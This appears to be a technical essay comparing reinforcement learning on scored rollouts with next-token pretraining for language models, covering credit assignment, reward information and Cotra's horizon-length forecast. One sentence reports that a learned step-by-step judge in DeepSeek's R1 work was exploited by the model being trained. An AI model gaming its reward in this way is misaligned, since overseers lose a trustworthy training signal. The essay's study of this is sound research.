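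In the solution with one fork, the model gives each route a probability of 0.5, and only one route leads to the answer. The reward R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the baseline b is 0.5. If p is a route's probability, the push on its score is (R − b)(1 − p) if the model took that route and −(R − b)p if it didn't.

| Route taken | Reward minus baseline | Push on the right route's score | Push on the wrong route's score |
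|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.5 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Wrong | −0.5 | +0.25 | −0.25 |

When the model takes the wrong route, training now lowers that route's probability directly because of where it led. But this push is no stronger than the one from teacher forcing, which would raise the right route's score by 0.5 whenever this fork appeared in the training text.

The policy gradient treats the other tokens differently from teacher forcing. If "begin" and "start" lead to success equally often, the pushes on them cancel over many rollouts, whereas teacher forcing keeps adjusting the model to match how often writers use each word. The push at the fork also depends on how much harm the wrong route does. If the model could recover from it half the time, the average push would fall from 0.25 to 0.125. If it always recovered, the average push would fall to zero. The next-token penalty would be the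 same in either case.

With a baseline of zero, only correct rollouts change the model. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the loss is then the same as that of ordinary next-token training on those rollouts. The average push in the example is still 0.25, because raising the probability of the right route lowers that of the wrong one. The Self-Taught Reasoner, an established method, works this way. It discards every rollout with zero reward and fine-tunes the model on the rest by next-token prediction (*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, 2025). So the ordinary next-token loss can train a model over a longer horizon if it is applied to text that the model wrote and that passed a test.

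### Scheduled sampling and MIXER

In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues at Google kept the token-by-token loss but let the model read some of its own output during training. Before each prediction, the model reads the true previous token with probability ε, and otherwise reads one that it has predicted itself. ε starts at 1, which is teacher forcing, and falls as training goes on.

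On image captions, this raised BLEU-4, a measure of overlap with captions written by people, from 28.8 to 30.6. The method also contributed to the winning entry in a captioning competition. A model that received only its own output as input from the start of training scored 11.2. When random words replaced the model's own, the score was 29.2, so a little of the gain may have come from noise.

The method is flawed because its targets always come from the original text. If the model writes "a" instead of "an" in the apple sentence, the next target is still "apple", so the model is trained to write "a apple".

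Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, showed that this problem is systematic. Suppose again that half of all texts continue with "New York" and half with "Los Angeles". A first word sampled from the model carries no information about which city the text names, so a sampled "New" comes before the target "Angeles" half the time. When ε reaches zero, the loss is lowest for a model that gives "York" and "Angeles" a probability of 0.5 each after either word. With ε held at 0.5, the model with the lowest loss still gives "Angeles" a probability of 0.25 after "New". More data can't correct this, so the objective is statistically inconsistent. Huszár speculates that the captioning system did well partly because its training stopped before it got that far.

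Ranzato and colleagues got rid of the token targets. Their method, MIXER, moves in stages from the ordinary loss to a reward for the whole sentence:

1. The network first learns by ordinary next-token prediction.
2. It then writes the last two or three words of each sentence itself. The earlier words keep the token loss, while the policy gradient trains the ending with a score for the complete sentence.
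3. Every few passes through the data, the part that the model writes grows by another two or three words, until it covers the whole sentence.

The reward was BLEU for translations and captions, and ROUGE-2, a similar measure of overlap, for summaries.

| Task | Token loss | Scheduled sampling | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising news | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| German to English translation | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
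| Image captions | 27.8 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

MIXER did best on all three tasks, but the texts were short, at most 25 words for translations and 15 for summaries and captions. The gains were also specific to the measure used as the reward. A summariser trained on ROUGE-2 scored 5.80 on BLEU, while the model trained with the token loss scored 8.16. Both measures score a sentence by its resemblance to a reference, so the model was still learning to imitate, but in whole sentences instead of single tokens.

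### Rewards for checkable answers

Developers now mostly reward results that a program can check, an approach called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the final answer with the known one, and for code it runs tests.

A common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model attempts each problem several times and the average reward serves as the baseline. If two of eight attempts succeed, the baseline is 0.25. Every token in the two correct attempts then gets a weight of +0.75, and every token in the other six gets −0.25, before any rescaling. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from the problem.

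DeepSeek's R1 is the best-documented early case. According to the company's January 2025 report, DeepSeek began by training a version called R1-Zero directly from the pretrained DeepSeek-V3, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. The reward depended on the final answer and on following a required format. The share of 2024 AIME problems that the model solved on the first attempt rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. Its answers also grew much longer, and it increasingly re-examined earlier steps, though the reward did not depend on its doing so.

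R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned on a few thousand worked examples and then applied reinforcement learning. It followed this with ordinary fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples, roughly three quarters of them reasoning rollouts that had passed a filter, and then a second round of reinforcement learning. R1's training therefore still relied partly on next-token prediction, applied to the model's own successful text.

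Nvidia also trained Nemotron 3 Super (2026) with pretraining, then fine-tuning on examples, then reinforcement learning. It trained the Nemotron 3 family in many environments at once, including multi-step tasks that use outside tools. In these tasks, an early choice affects both what the tools return and what the model writes next.

### Why pretraining has to come first

A model with random parameters would almost never earn a reward. Ranzato and colleagues put the vocabulary of a typical text task at about 10,000 words, which allows 10⁴⁰ different ten-word headlines. A trained model of that period effectively narrowed the choice to about 50 words at each step. That still leaves about 10¹⁷ headlines, but the sensible ones are among the most probable. When Ranzato and colleagues tried the policy gradient starting from random parameters, it never converged in a reasonable time.

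The fork example shows the same dependence on a smaller scale. With ten forks and even odds at each, one solution in 1,024 succeeds, and the average push at each fork is 0.0005. If pretraining has raised the probability of the right route to 0.9 at each fork, the push is 0.035, about 70 times as strong.

How much pretraining a model needs before reinforcement learning helps depends on the task. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a 1-billion-parameter model at various points in its pretraining. After 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the GSM8K school maths problems from about 2 to about 18 per cent. At a 2 per cent success rate, 16 attempts have a 28 per cent chance of producing at least one correct answer to learn from. The method was unreliable at this stage, and some runs between 4 and 10 billion tokens didn't improve at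 all.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found less benefit from starting reinforcement learning early in chess experiments. Weakly pretrained models gained little from it, and the loss at the end of pretraining predicted how well a model would play after reinforcement learning. However, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning increased with the total budget.

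### Bringing rewards into pretraining

Problems with checkable answers are scarce compared with ordinary text. Several groups have therefore tried to make ordinary text supply the reward.

*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) has the model reason in writing before it predicts what comes next. Many tokens can be predicted without reasoning, so a small model first selects the positions where the next token is hard to guess. The main model then makes eight attempts at each of these positions. An attempt earns 1 if its prediction exactly matches the start of the true continuation, up to the end of a token, and 0 otherwise.

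The method raised next-token accuracy from 41.6 to 45.1 per cent on the easiest of three sets of positions and from 20.4 to 23.8 per cent on the hardest. The first figure in each pair is the starting model's accuracy when predicting directly, since it scored below 4 per cent when it had to reason first. Despite its name, the method started with a 14-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason from R1's outputs, rather than pretraining one from scratch. The text came from 4,428 competition problems and their solutions.

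Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, object that such a start makes it unclear whether the method helps base models. They also replace the all-or-nothing reward with a graded one:

r = log p(next token | text, thought) − log p̄(next token | text).

Here p̄ comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that is not given the thought. If the copy gives "apple" a probability of 0.40 after "She ate an" and a thought raises it to 0.60, the thought gets a reward of 0.41. A thought that lowers the probability to 0.30 gets −0.29. The model generates 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens each, and only the thoughts' tokens receive a gradient. To save compute, Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied this at only one position per document.

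A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained in this way averaged 36.0 per cent on mathematics and science tests, compared with 30.9 per cent for one that continued ordinary pretraining on the same tokens. In a separate test with equal compute, this method scored 43.4 per cent and ordinary pretraining scored 38.0 per cent, even though ordinary pretraining used 35 times as much text. This method also scored higher than Dong and colleagues' method at equal compute, by 42.9 to 35.7 per cent.

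*Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends the target to a whole sentence. The model reasons, predicts the next sentence, and earns a reward of 1 if a judge model rates the prediction as having the same meaning as the start of the real continuation. In a second task, the model fills in a missing sentence and is also given the sentence after it. A base model can't follow such instructions, so it first needs some supervised fine-tuning.

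Researchers usually check whether the gains remain after the training that models get anyway. The table gives each method's lead in percentage points over a comparison model, before and after both models received the same further training with verifiable rewards. For Hatamizadeh and colleagues, this training also included fine-tuning on examples. The tests differ between rows, and the figures for Li and colleagues are averages over five mathematics tests.

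| Method | Model size | Lead before | Lead after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | 14 billion | 5.1 | 5.6 |
| Hatamizadeh and colleagues | 1.7 billion | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| Hatamizadeh and colleagues | 12 billion | 18.5 | 2.8 |
| Li and colleagues | 4 billion | 5.8 | 1.8 |

In Hatamizadeh and colleagues' experiments, the lead shrank in absolute terms after later training, by half in the small model and by much more in the large one, although they describe the gains as compounding. The 12-billion-parameter model's score on the MMLU exam questions rose from 54 to 79 per cent after 250 million tokens, while the later training alone took the comparison model to 74. Much of the early gain probably came from things that later training also teaches, such as working towards an answer in the expected form. The lead held up only in Dong and colleagues' experiment, which used 256 problems for further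 training and 200 for testing.

These methods lengthen the horizon less than they seem to. A mistake within a thought of thousands of tokens can lose the model its reward. But the thought ends in a prediction of only the next token or sentence, and the document then continues as its human author wrote it, so a wrong prediction never affects the text that follows.

Two later methods depart from this design. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), the model writes 16 continuations of a passage during continued pretraining. A judge model compares them for quality, factual accuracy or safety, and training favours the preferred text over a rejected one. For safety, the comparison also includes the original continuation. Here the score covers what the model wrote, but it is only as good as the judge. *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) returns to problems with checkable answers but hides the question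 when it updates the model, so the update treats the reasoning like pretraining text.

### Reward and imitation compared on planning tasks

Wang and colleagues made the most controlled comparison, on a random graph of 100 nodes. In the path-star task the prompt lists the graph's arrows, but here the model has to learn them from example paths. The researchers first trained a one-layer transformer to imitate ten randomly generated paths for each of about a fifth of the possible start-goal pairs. They then kept training one copy on the same paths, while they had another copy write its own paths between the same pairs and rewarded the valid ones. On pairs that neither copy had seen, accuracy fell steadily for the copy trained to imitate and rose for the copy trained with rewards.

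Wang and colleagues prove that the ideal imitator picks each next node as often as it appears in the data for the same current node and goal. If a combination of current node and goal never occurs in the data, nothing determines the model's choice. Suppose one example path runs from 5 to 1 and another from 1 to 8. If no example passes through 5 on the way to 8, imitation doesn't teach the model to join the two paths. A model that explores may try the joined path and, when rewarded, learn from it.

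By the paper's theorem, however, the rewarded model was also learning by imitation, using its own correct paths as examples. The experiment therefore shows the value of a growing supply of correct paths. A model trained to imitate the same new paths, supplied from another source, might have done as well.

The rewarded model also lost variety, ending up with a single path for each pair even where many were valid, and further training then lowered its accuracy on new pairs. A penalty for moving away from the starting model preserved more variety but limited how accurate the model could become. Another algorithm, Q-learning, trains the model to estimate the best reward it can still reach after each possible next node. A model trained this way kept its variety and did significantly better on new pairs when it was penalized for every arrow it used that doesn't exist and rewarded for arriving.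 It learned almost nothing when it was rewarded only for a complete valid path.

Results from larger models agree, though their causes are harder to isolate. *CARL* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning beat imitation on planning benchmarks and offers two reasons, both of them faults in the example data. The examples often gave the finished plan without the reasoning behind it, and they gave one plan where several would have worked. Xu and colleagues' path-star models, which imitated written-out searches, did not have these problems.

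In *Beyond ReAct* (2025), a model plans a set of tool calls and how they depend on one another. Trained by imitation alone, the model got 29.5 per cent of plans exactly right, and adding reinforcement learning raised this to 31.9 per cent. According to the paper, imitation taught the 8-billion-parameter model which tools to pick, and reinforcement learning taught it to connect them correctly. This fits the idea that rewards help most with the structure of a plan, but the gain of 2.4 points is small.

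### New plans or more reliable ones

A higher score after reinforcement learning can mean that the model has found solutions it could not produce before, or that it more often produces solutions it could already find. To tell these apart, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. In 2025 Yue and colleagues found that base models catch up with their trained versions as k grows. According to the summary of this result in *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), the base model is ahead by the time k reaches the hundreds, and it can solve nearly every problem that its trained version can. The loss of variety that Wang and colleagues observed would produce this pattern.

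*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model, always choosing the most probable token, got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. With random sampling, the original model solved them in 23.5 per cent of single attempts and solved all 29 at least once in 64 attempts. The sample is small and the problems are easy, and the paper acknowledges that longer training can modestly improve reasoning.

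*What Outcome RL Buys* points out that a model can also fail by running out of tokens before it answers. The paper therefore counts a gain as new knowledge only if the base model finishes all eight of its attempts and gets every one wrong. By this standard, training on outcomes mostly helped the model finish its answers and solve problems more reliably, and only rarely enabled it to solve new ones. In the chess experiments, too, reinforcement learning improved the first attempt without consistently improving the best of 16 attempts, and on harder positions it could reinforce wrong moves.

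*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reviews several studies that trace the improvement from RL to a few tokens where the base model was undecided. Substituting the trained model's choices into the base model's output at those tokens recovers most of the trained model's accuracy. The policy gradient should produce this pattern, because its updates to tokens that don't affect the result cancel out.

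The strongest evidence for new abilities comes from artificial tasks in which researchers control everything the model has seen. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) used a made-up grammar with problems of graded difficulty. On the two hard groups, the pretrained model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts per problem. If each attempt had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the model would have solved about 10 per cent of these problems. After reinforcement learning, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. The training strengthened weak versions of the individual steps that the model already had and combined them into procedures. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues for the same mechanism, in which rewards on sub-tasks that the model can already solve let it build longer chains that it could not build before.

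Both sides agree that a model learns nothing from rollouts that never succeed, so it has to learn the individual steps from pretraining or from easier problems. They disagree about whether a new combination of old steps counts as new. That disagreement matters less to the dead-end argument than the change in reliability does. The model with ten even forks will probably succeed at least once in 1,024 attempts, so by the pass@k standard it can already solve the problem. But orthonormal was concerned that the model would usually reach a dead end, and a model that goes from one success in 1,024 attempts to nine in ten has largely stopped doing so.

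It is harder to tell which account fits the large models that people use. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* raises this objection to earlier work on combining skills, which started from a large pretrained model. The model's training text may already have included the combined procedure, in which case reinforcement learning would only have made the model use it more often.

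## Why scoring long outputs is expensive and unstable

orthonormal expected a longer horizon to make training both more expensive and more finicky, and training on rollouts has turned out to be both. The model has to write thousands of tokens to earn a single score. Developers have made the method work anyway, mostly by starting from a pretrained model that needs only a small correction.

### Most of the time goes on writing

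Under teacher forcing, the whole text exists before training starts, so a transformer can process all its positions at once. A rollout has to be generated in order, because each token depends on the ones before it. The amount of arithmetic per token is about the same in both cases, but during generation the processor must read the model's parameters from memory again for every new token. If a model has 8 billion parameters of two bytes each and the processor reads 3,200 gigabytes per second, reading the parameters takes 5 milliseconds per token, or 50 seconds for a rollout of 10,000 tokens. Generating many rollouts in parallel lets them share each read, but the tokens within each rollout must still be generated one after another.

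*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites earlier measurements in which generating responses took roughly 70, 85 and over 90 per cent of the training step time. The share depends mainly on response length. In *History Rhymes* (2025), generation took 91 per cent of the time for a mathematics model and 84 per cent for a code model when the limit was 16,000 tokens, and over 95 per cent when it was 32,000 or more. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) measured at least 50 per cent for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

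*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which describes the training of two models to reason in Cantonese, shows how longer outputs increase the share of time spent on generation. In the first stage of reinforcement learning, which used little compute, generation took 37 per cent of the time for the 8-billion-parameter model and 23 per cent for the 30-billion one. In the second stage the reasoning grew longer, and the shares rose to 81 and 87 per cent. That stage used 1,697 GPU-hours, about five times as many as continued pretraining, fine-tuning on examples and preference training combined (excluding the original pretraining, which was done by others). Checking the answers took only about 11 seconds over the 150 steps of the first stage.

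A few very long rollouts account for much of the waiting. In one step that *EfficientRollout* (2026) timed, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model finished half its rollouts within 10 seconds and 99 per cent within 30, but the last one took about 123 seconds. So the hardware spent three quarters of the time working on at most 1 per cent of the rollouts. The model can't learn from the batch until the last rollout is complete, unless the developer accepts a less accurate update.

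Faster generation speeds up training by a smaller factor, because the other stages of each training step take as long as before. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) used drafted tokens to make generation 1.77 times as fast in one setting, with no visible effect on accuracy, but the whole training step became only 1.41 times as fast. *SRT* (2026) takes its drafts from the model's earlier answers to the same question, which often resemble the new ones. This resemblance also suggests that much of this compute-intensive text may contain little the model hasn't already seen.

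### One bit at most

A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, as much as the result of a fair coin toss. It carries that much only when the model succeeds half the time. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

The table gives this average and the share of groups of 16 attempts in which every attempt gets the same score. Methods such as GRPO, which compare attempts only with each other, get no training signal from those groups.

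| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Groups of 16 that give no signal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.003% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 18.5% |
| 1% | 0.081 | 85.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 98.4% |

At a success rate of 0.1 per cent, the model fails nearly every time, so each failure carries almost no information. A success carries about 10 bits, but at 10,000 tokens per attempt the model has to write 10 million tokens, on average, to get one. The same arithmetic applies to problems the model almost always solves, so raising reliability from 99 to 99.9 per cent also takes a lot of compute.

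The philosopher Toby Ord compared these figures with pretraining in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025). He estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of information for most of pretraining. A rollout of 10,000 tokens with a pass-or-fail score provides at most 0.0001 bits per token. For long tasks at the limit of what models could do in 2025, Ord guesses that a rollout takes about a million tokens, which lowers the maximum to a millionth of a bit per token. He concludes that the shift to reinforcement learning has cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000.

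An experiment in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* is consistent with this. The company froze a model's parameters and trained only a small add-on called a low-rank adapter. In supervised training, small adapters fell behind once they lacked the capacity to store more from the data. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, even the smallest adapter, with about 3 million parameters, learned as well as a model with all its parameters trained. Training on one set of problems supplied at most 320,000 bits (one per attempt, with 32 attempts at each of 10,000 problems). By the same count, DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned from at most 5.3 million bits. The experiment shows that these models needed only a small change. It is weaker evidence that the rewards carried little information, because a small adapter could hold a simple change however many bits the rewards carried.

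Rewards carry little information, yet *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative blog essay, points out that reinforcement learning can bring large gains within ten updates, which pretraining never does. It suggests that the few bits in a reward all concern the task, while most of the many bits in pretraining go to predicting tokens that have no bearing on success. Ord had allowed for something like this, noting that the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board has little value.

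In the solution with one fork, a model at even odds learns one bit about the right route from a worked solution and one bit from the score of its own attempt. The thousands of other bits in the worked solution concern wording, notation and routine steps, so Ord's ratio doesn't hold for this one decision. The gap returns when there are more forks. With ten forks at even odds, a worked solution provides 10 bits about the route, while the score of an attempt that succeeds once in 1,024 times provides 0.011 on average. The scarcity is therefore much more severe for problems the model can barely solve than for those it solves half the time.

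Ord thinks training with rewards will sacrifice breadth. He argues that pretraining on all kinds of human writing improves a model at thousands of things nobody had in mind, while rewards improve it mainly at what they measure. The essay also describes the gains from rewards as narrow. Neither source tests this by comparing models trained in the two ways on equal budgets.

In a separate paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's published benchmark results to estimate that developers have to increase reinforcement learning compute 10,000-fold to match the gain from letting a model write 100 times as much. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast and that the data on reinforcement learning are limited. Even if the estimate is right, scarce information can't fully explain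 it. If every token carried a thousandth as much information throughout training, each gain would take a thousand times as much compute, but the ratio between the compute needed for one gain and the next would stay the same. To change that ratio, the information per token would have to keep falling as training went on. It does fall when rollouts get longer, but nobody has shown that it falls fast enough.

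### Which token earned the reward

Unlike a worked solution, a score for the whole rollout also does not show where the right choice was, so the training procedure has to estimate this by comparing many rollouts. This problem, called credit assignment, gets harder with length because every irrelevant token adds noise.

In the solution with one fork and a baseline of 0.5, each rollout pushes the right route's score up by 0.25, whichever route the model took. Suppose that at each of the other 999 tokens the model chooses between two words, such as "begin" and "start", with equal odds and no effect on the result. Each of these choices also gets a push of 0.25, but its direction is random. In the worst case, all the pushes act on the same parameter. After n rollouts, the useful pushes then add up to 0.25n, while the random ones mostly cancel and leave a typical remainder of 0.25 × √(999n). The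 useful total matches this remainder after 999 rollouts. With 10,000 tokens instead of 1,000, that takes 9,999 rollouts.

So the variance of the gradient, which measures how much it varies between rollouts, grows in proportion to length here, and so does the number of rollouts needed. In a real network the pushes are spread over billions of parameters, and many tokens are so predictable that they get almost no push, so the noise should grow more slowly. But this noise also undermines part of the essay's explanation. The essay describes the gradients of reinforcement learning as pointing only towards success, but they do so only on average, and in any single rollout most of them are noise. It also reports that fine-tuning a model on its own successful rollouts works less well than reinforcement learning, and attributes this to the noise from predicting every token. But Wang and colleagues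 proved that the two methods have the same loss when the baseline is zero. Any advantage of reinforcement learning must therefore come from something else, such as learning from failures or drawing fresh rollouts after every update.

### What the remedies cost

The remedy that takes the least compute is a good baseline. If a model succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the baseline is zero, the average squared weight on an irrelevant token is 0.9. Subtracting the average reward reduces it to 0.09, so the model needs about a tenth as many rollouts. This barely helps on hard problems, because at a success rate of 0.1 per cent the average reward is already close to zero. Estimating the average also takes several attempts at every problem, and when they all get the same reward, they provide no training signal. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* reduces this waste by generating rollouts in rounds and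 moving the remaining ones to problems where the results vary.

A baseline treats all the tokens in a rollout alike, but a learned value estimate can distinguish between them. A second network takes the unfinished text as input and predicts the eventual reward, and each token gets credit for how much it changes the prediction. In the fork example, a perfect estimate would stay at 0.5 until the fork, then jump to 1 or drop to 0, so no other token would get credit or blame and the noise would be gone. However, the second network has to be trained and run, and it introduces bias whenever its predictions are wrong. They are most likely to be wrong in a dead end, where the text so far looks acceptable. According to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, value estimates were standard in earlier reinforcement learning but do worse in language models than simply comparing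 attempts.

Developers can also score each reasoning step. A rollout with 20 scored steps could carry up to 20 bits, and a bad step would be penalised where it occurs. But someone has to decide what counts as a step and whether it is right. DeepSeek's report on R1 lists step-by-step scoring among the company's unsuccessful attempts. Steps were hard to define in general reasoning, automatic judgements were unreliable, and a learned judge was prone to exploitation by the model and needed retraining. Finer scores for the final result avoid some of these problems, but Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from them.

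A curriculum instead avoids low success rates by starting with easier problems. A model with even odds of taking the right route at each fork solves half the problems with a single fork and gets a full bit of information from each attempt. Once it takes the right route 90 per cent of the time, it solves 35 per cent of the problems with ten forks, up from 0.1 per cent, and can start learning from those. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) applies this idea to models that use tools over many rounds, adjusting the number of rounds allowed to the model's competence. A curriculum requires easier versions of the task, which arithmetic and path-finding have in large numbers. It's less obvious what an easier version of running a company would be, or whether mastering it would teach a model what matters in the real task.

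### Effective horizon length

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, from July 2020, the same month as orthonormal's essay, estimates how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), which she defines as AI that would speed up economic growth about tenfold. Her forecast uses the human brain as a guide to the system's size and includes the extra computation needed when feedback takes longer.

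Her formula is

training compute = F × H × K P^α.

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, a unit of experience set by how fast a person would read or act. P is the number of parameters, and K P^α is the number of data points needed to train them. H is the effective horizon length. Cotra's definition, quoted in AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, is how much data the model must process, on average, before one can tell with a given confidence whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. Delayed consequences and rare or noisy scores lengthen H. For next-token prediction, H is about one token.

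Cotra's example is a model that can learn any new video game as quickly as a person can. She assumes a horizon of one hour, or 3,600 seconds, and a model with 3 billion parameters that performs 10¹¹ operations per subjective second. With K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, the model needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁰ data points. Training then takes 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which she prices at $200 million. If one second were enough to judge each change, training would cost about $60,000.

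For a transformative model, she considered three ranges of horizon:

| Horizon | Median length | Median training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 32 seconds | 10³¹ |
| Medium | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Long | About a year | 10³⁸ |

Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty, and in the table, changing H alone changes the estimate by a factor of ten million.

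She took the long horizon seriously because evolution may have needed whole lifetimes to select the animals that learned best. But she also gave reasons to expect a shorter one. People can reward behaviour now that will pay off later, as adults do when they praise a child for brushing its teeth. A long behaviour may also be simple enough to learn from few examples. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 trained with a horizon of about two minutes, although games lasted about 20, and it beat strong players mainly through fast tactics.

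If a model learns some things over seconds and others over months, its average horizon depends heavily on the mix. In one of Cotra's versions, a fraction q of the data goes to skills with the shortest horizon, the same fraction of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on up to a horizon of about 32 years. The effective horizon is 4.4 years when q is 0.2 and 15 minutes when q is 0.8.

### Does the cost really multiply?

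Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) tested the effect of a longer horizon with everything else held fixed in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*. They used reinforcement learning to train small networks to label handwritten digits. Each answer earned its reward immediately and had no influence on the next digit. They then had the algorithm credit each answer with later rewards too, over a horizon h that they varied from 1 to 256 steps. Those later rewards were only noise, so the experiment isolates the difficulty of not knowing which action earned which reward.

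In theory, the variance of the gradient should then be about

Σ + Π × (h + 1/h − 2),

where Σ is the variance that the task has anyway and Π measures the noise from misplaced credit. The number of samples should follow the variance, because a batch twice as large cancels out twice the variance. Suppose Σ is 100 and Π is 1. Lengthening the horizon from 1 step to 100 raises the total from 100 to 198, so the cost only doubles. Going on to 1,000 steps raises it to 1,098, and beyond that the cost grows almost in proportion to the horizon.

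The experiment agreed with the theory fairly well. The number of samples needed to reach 99 per cent accuracy rose linearly with horizon length from a fixed starting amount, though the fit was worse for short horizons and larger networks. Hilton and colleagues say this both supports and refines Cotra's account. The number of samples becomes proportional to horizon length only once the fixed amount is negligible by comparison, and they don't know whether that ever happens in realistic tasks.

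Digit labelling leaves out most of what makes long tasks hard. The network never has to discover a rare sequence of actions, and no early mistake spoils what comes later, so a real task could need more training than the straight line suggests. In the same study, a model of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on digit labelling with a one-step horizon. Longer delays are a plausible reason, but the tasks differ in many other ways. The networks also all started from random parameters, so they are a poor guide to a pretrained language model.

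*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at Epoch, concludes that Cotra's multiplier is too hard to measure for quantitative forecasts. Applying it naively will also overestimate the cost, because developers can do most of the training on short tasks and use only a little data from the long one. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) gives another reason for caution about forecasting, because it found that average reward in small runs did not predict average reward in large ones. A rating modelled on chess Elo scores did extrapolate from small runs to large ones, but the study argues against expecting such laws in every environment.

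### Long tasks since 2020

Models have since become much better at long tasks, at a far lower cost than simple multiplication would suggest. The usual measure is the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR originally estimated that this horizon doubled every seven months and, according to the AI Futures Project, has suggested that training on outcomes sped up the growth from 2024. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a look back at Cotra's forecast, puts the best models' time horizons in the range of hours, close to a day.

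METR's horizon is the length of a task that a model can do, while Cotra's is the amount of experience it takes to judge a change to the model. People often confuse the two because they share a name. The retrospective rules out Cotra's shortest range on the grounds that models can already do tasks lasting seconds without having transformed anything. That doesn't follow, because a model might acquire day-long abilities from training that consists almost entirely of short feedback.

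R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts, even at 10,000 tokens each, come to 53 billion tokens, less than 0.4 per cent of the 14.8 trillion used to pretrain its base model, DeepSeek-V3. If each rollout counts as a horizon of 10,000 tokens and each pretraining token as a horizon of one, the average horizon across all the training tokens is about 37 tokens. This may not be the right way to average, and the tasks were mathematics problems with answers a program could check. Still, the result favours one of the views Cotra considered, that a model gets most of its ability from short-horizon training, which takes less compute, and long-horizon training adjusts the result.

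Cotra's forecast of transformative AI around the 2050s now looks late to most people who follow the field, but the horizon it assumed was probably not the main reason. The retrospective attributes most of the error to better algorithms. Algorithms, spending and hardware together raised effective compute 10.7-fold a year, compared with the forecast's assumption of about 3.6-fold. Some of the algorithmic progress may have been in finding ways around long horizons, in which case the two explanations overlap.

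### Where training goes wrong

A training run may fail even if the developer can afford it. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, failed attempts used another 775 GPU-hours, nearly a third of the total for the main reinforcement learning stage. Some such failures are ordinary crashes, but others result from the training method.

Training on scores for whole outputs can also reduce the variety of a model's attempts. Suppose two routes both lead to the answer. If the model happens to take the first more often in its successful attempts, training makes that route more likely, and this repeats until the model stops trying the other. Rewards can't bring back a route that never appears in a rollout. Wang and colleagues' path-finding model lost variety in this way, and a penalty for moving away from the starting model preserved more of it but also limited accuracy. Losing variety also wastes computation, because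 attempts that are all alike get the same score.

A developer can keep its processors busy by continuing to train the model while slow rollouts finish, but those rollouts are then stale, because an older version of the model generated them. Suppose the old version took the wrong route half the time and the current one takes it 10 per cent of the time. Half of the stale rollouts will contain a mistake that the model now makes much less often. The standard fix is to multiply each token's contribution by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the old one. The wrong route then gets a weight of 0.2 and the right one 1.8, which restores the correct proportions.

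The same error occurs even without any delay, because developers usually generate text with one program and train with another. The two programs round numbers differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. According to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, engineers used to ignore such differences because they had no visible effect on the output, but in reinforcement learning the differences can make training collapse. Game-playing systems of the previous decade could train on far older data. The essay suggests that language models may be more sensitive because pretraining has already adjusted them so finely that a small consistent error almost always makes them worse.

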